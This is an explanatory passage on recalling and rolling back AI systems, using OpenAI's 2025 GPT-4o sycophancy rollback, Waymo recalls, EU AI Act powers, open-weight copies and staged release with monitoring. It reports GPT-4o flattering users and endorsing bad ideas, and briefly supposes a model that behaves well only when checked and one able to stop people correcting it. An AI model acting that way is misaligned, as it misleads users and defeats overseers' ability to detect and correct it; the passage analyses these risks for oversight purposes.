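OpenAI carried out a much faster recall in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked helpful, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's first assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

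Before release, the update did well in automatic evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial could not have settled the matter, because it measured approval and the defect was a tendency to seek approval. A larger trial would only have measured approval more precisely. The testers who felt uneasy had better evidence, although they could not quantify it.

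The removal went as follows:

| Date in April 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24–25 | OpenAI releases the update to users |
| 25–27 | Complaints arrive, and staff review them along with internal signals |
| Late on 27 | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| 28 | It starts to restore the previous version |
| 29 | The restoration is complete, after about 24 hours |

OpenAI fully removed the update about five days after it began releasing it, the same time as in the file assistant example. The number of violations is unknown because OpenAI published no rate of flattering answers. Even at one harmful answer per 10,000 conversations, a service of that size would have produced many thousands of harmful answers in five days. OpenAI could act this quickly because it ran the model on its own computers and had kept a previous version that people already knew. Waymo had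 no earlier software that handled closed lanes correctly, so it had to suspend freeway trips and develop new software.

### Who can order a recall

Under American vehicle law, the manufacturer usually decides on a recall. If it concludes that a vehicle has a safety-related defect, it must report this to NHTSA within five working days and repair the defect free of charge. Waymo's board decided on the June recall on a Monday, and NHTSA dates the report to that Friday. If a manufacturer refuses, the regulator can investigate, hear its objections and order a recall. Companies often call a recall "voluntary" when no such order was necessary, but they are still legally required to act once they have identified a defect.

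States can act separately against driverless cars through the permits they grant. California restricted Waymo's permit eight days before the company filed its federal recall. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, rules adopted in 2026 provide for broader data reporting, and companies whose cars enter an area closed for an emergency may face restrictions or suspension. The California State Assembly notes that Cruise, once Waymo's main competitor, lost both its permit to carry passengers and its permit to test without a driver.

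The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a recall from a withdrawal. A recall aims to get an AI system back from the organisations that use it, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal stops a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. OpenAI's rollback of its GPT-4o update was closer to a recall, since people were already using the update.

Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules. If they don't, national authorities can order them to and give them at most 15 working days. A file assistant that wrongly deletes 100 folders a day would delete about 2,100 more in those three weeks. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

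No American law gives a federal regulator the same power over language models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them would require approval before an advanced model is released. None had become law by early December 2026. Blocking a model before release prevents harm that a recall can only limit. However, the government would have to recognise the danger from tests, and OpenAI's tests did not reveal the flattery in GPT-4o.

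### When recall fails

A recall can't begin until somebody notices the violations. If users take a month to notice a missing folder, a defect that deletes 100 folders a day will have deleted about 3,000 before the first complaints arrive, and the 30-day backups of the earliest ones will have expired. Violations by a model that behaves well whenever it detects that it is being checked could go unnoticed for much longer. Some harms never produce a complaint. People who enjoy flattery have no reason to report it, and children in front of a school bus don't report violations to Waymo.

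Recall also depends on the developer controlling every copy of the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters learned in training, anyone can download them and run the model themselves. The developer can remove the download page, which is a withdrawal in the European sense, but it cannot disable copies already downloaded. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly, and Meta's takedown requests could not recover the copies people had already made.

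Suppose 30% of the file assistant's use is on downloaded copies, and a defect causes 100 wrongful deletions a day in total. The developers withdraw their own version after five days, when there have been 500 wrongful deletions. The downloaded copies continue to cause 30 a day. If their use halves every 90 days as people change to newer models, they will cause about 3,900 more, nearly eight times as many as before the recall. A published repair helps only those who install it, and someone who wants the harmful behaviour can keep the old version.

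Developers and users are reluctant to switch off a system they depend on. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. A safety recall could meet the same resistance, though this replacement was not one. A hospital that has let the assistant reorganise all its records may be unable to work without it, even after learning of a dangerous defect. Waymo's passengers could give up freeway trips more easily because they could still take slower roads.

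If a single violation does permanent harm, a recall comes too late for the first victim. The formula helps decide how much effort to put into faster removal, but even the fastest removal leaves the expected number of violations above zero. In the extreme case, an AI is capable enough to stop people from correcting it, and its first failure could also prevent the recall.

Repairs can introduce new errors, as the school-bus update of August 2025 seems to have done. Returning to an earlier version is less risky because that version has a record in real use, but its old faults return too. OpenAI took a full day to roll back GPT-4o in order to keep the service stable. The legal notice may also come long after the repair. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, filed in 2025, concerns cars that had hit chains and gates while running software the company stopped using in November 2024.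 Passengers who relied on recall notices would have learned of the defect months after that software was retired.

### Staged release and monitoring

Developers can reduce most of these problems by releasing a system to a few users first. Suppose the file assistant's developers give a new version 1% of the daily tasks. A defect that occurs once in 10,000 tasks then causes one violation a day instead of 100. Over five days it causes 5 violations instead of 500, and if removal takes two more days, it causes another 2 instead of 200.

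The smaller group also produces fewer reports, so a short trial is of little use without good monitoring. If one user in ten reports a lost folder and the developers act on the third report, a five-day trial has only about a 1.4% chance of revealing the defect. The developers would probably conclude that the version is safe and release it to everyone. If they relied on users' reports, they would need a trial of about a month. But if an automatic monitor catches 90% of violations, the chance of at least three reports within five days rises to 83%.

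Even a perfect monitor would probably not detect an error that occurs once in a million tasks, because the trial would contain only 50,000 tasks and the error would be unlikely to occur in it. Developers have to keep monitoring after the full release and be ready to reverse it.

The deletion gate can stop a violation at once, so monitoring is more useful for violations that take time to recognise, such as flattery or a filing system that gradually becomes impossible to navigate. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to stop a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to let some users try new versions before release and comment on them, which could reveal faults that thumbs-up ratings hide.

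Staging helps with downloadable models only if the defect appears before publication, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Between February and November 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, and watched for misuse of the smaller ones before publishing the largest. A developer could also run a model on its own computers for several months before publishing the weights. Had the file assistant's developers done this, they could have found the defect while they still controlled every copy and prevented the 3,900 later deletions.
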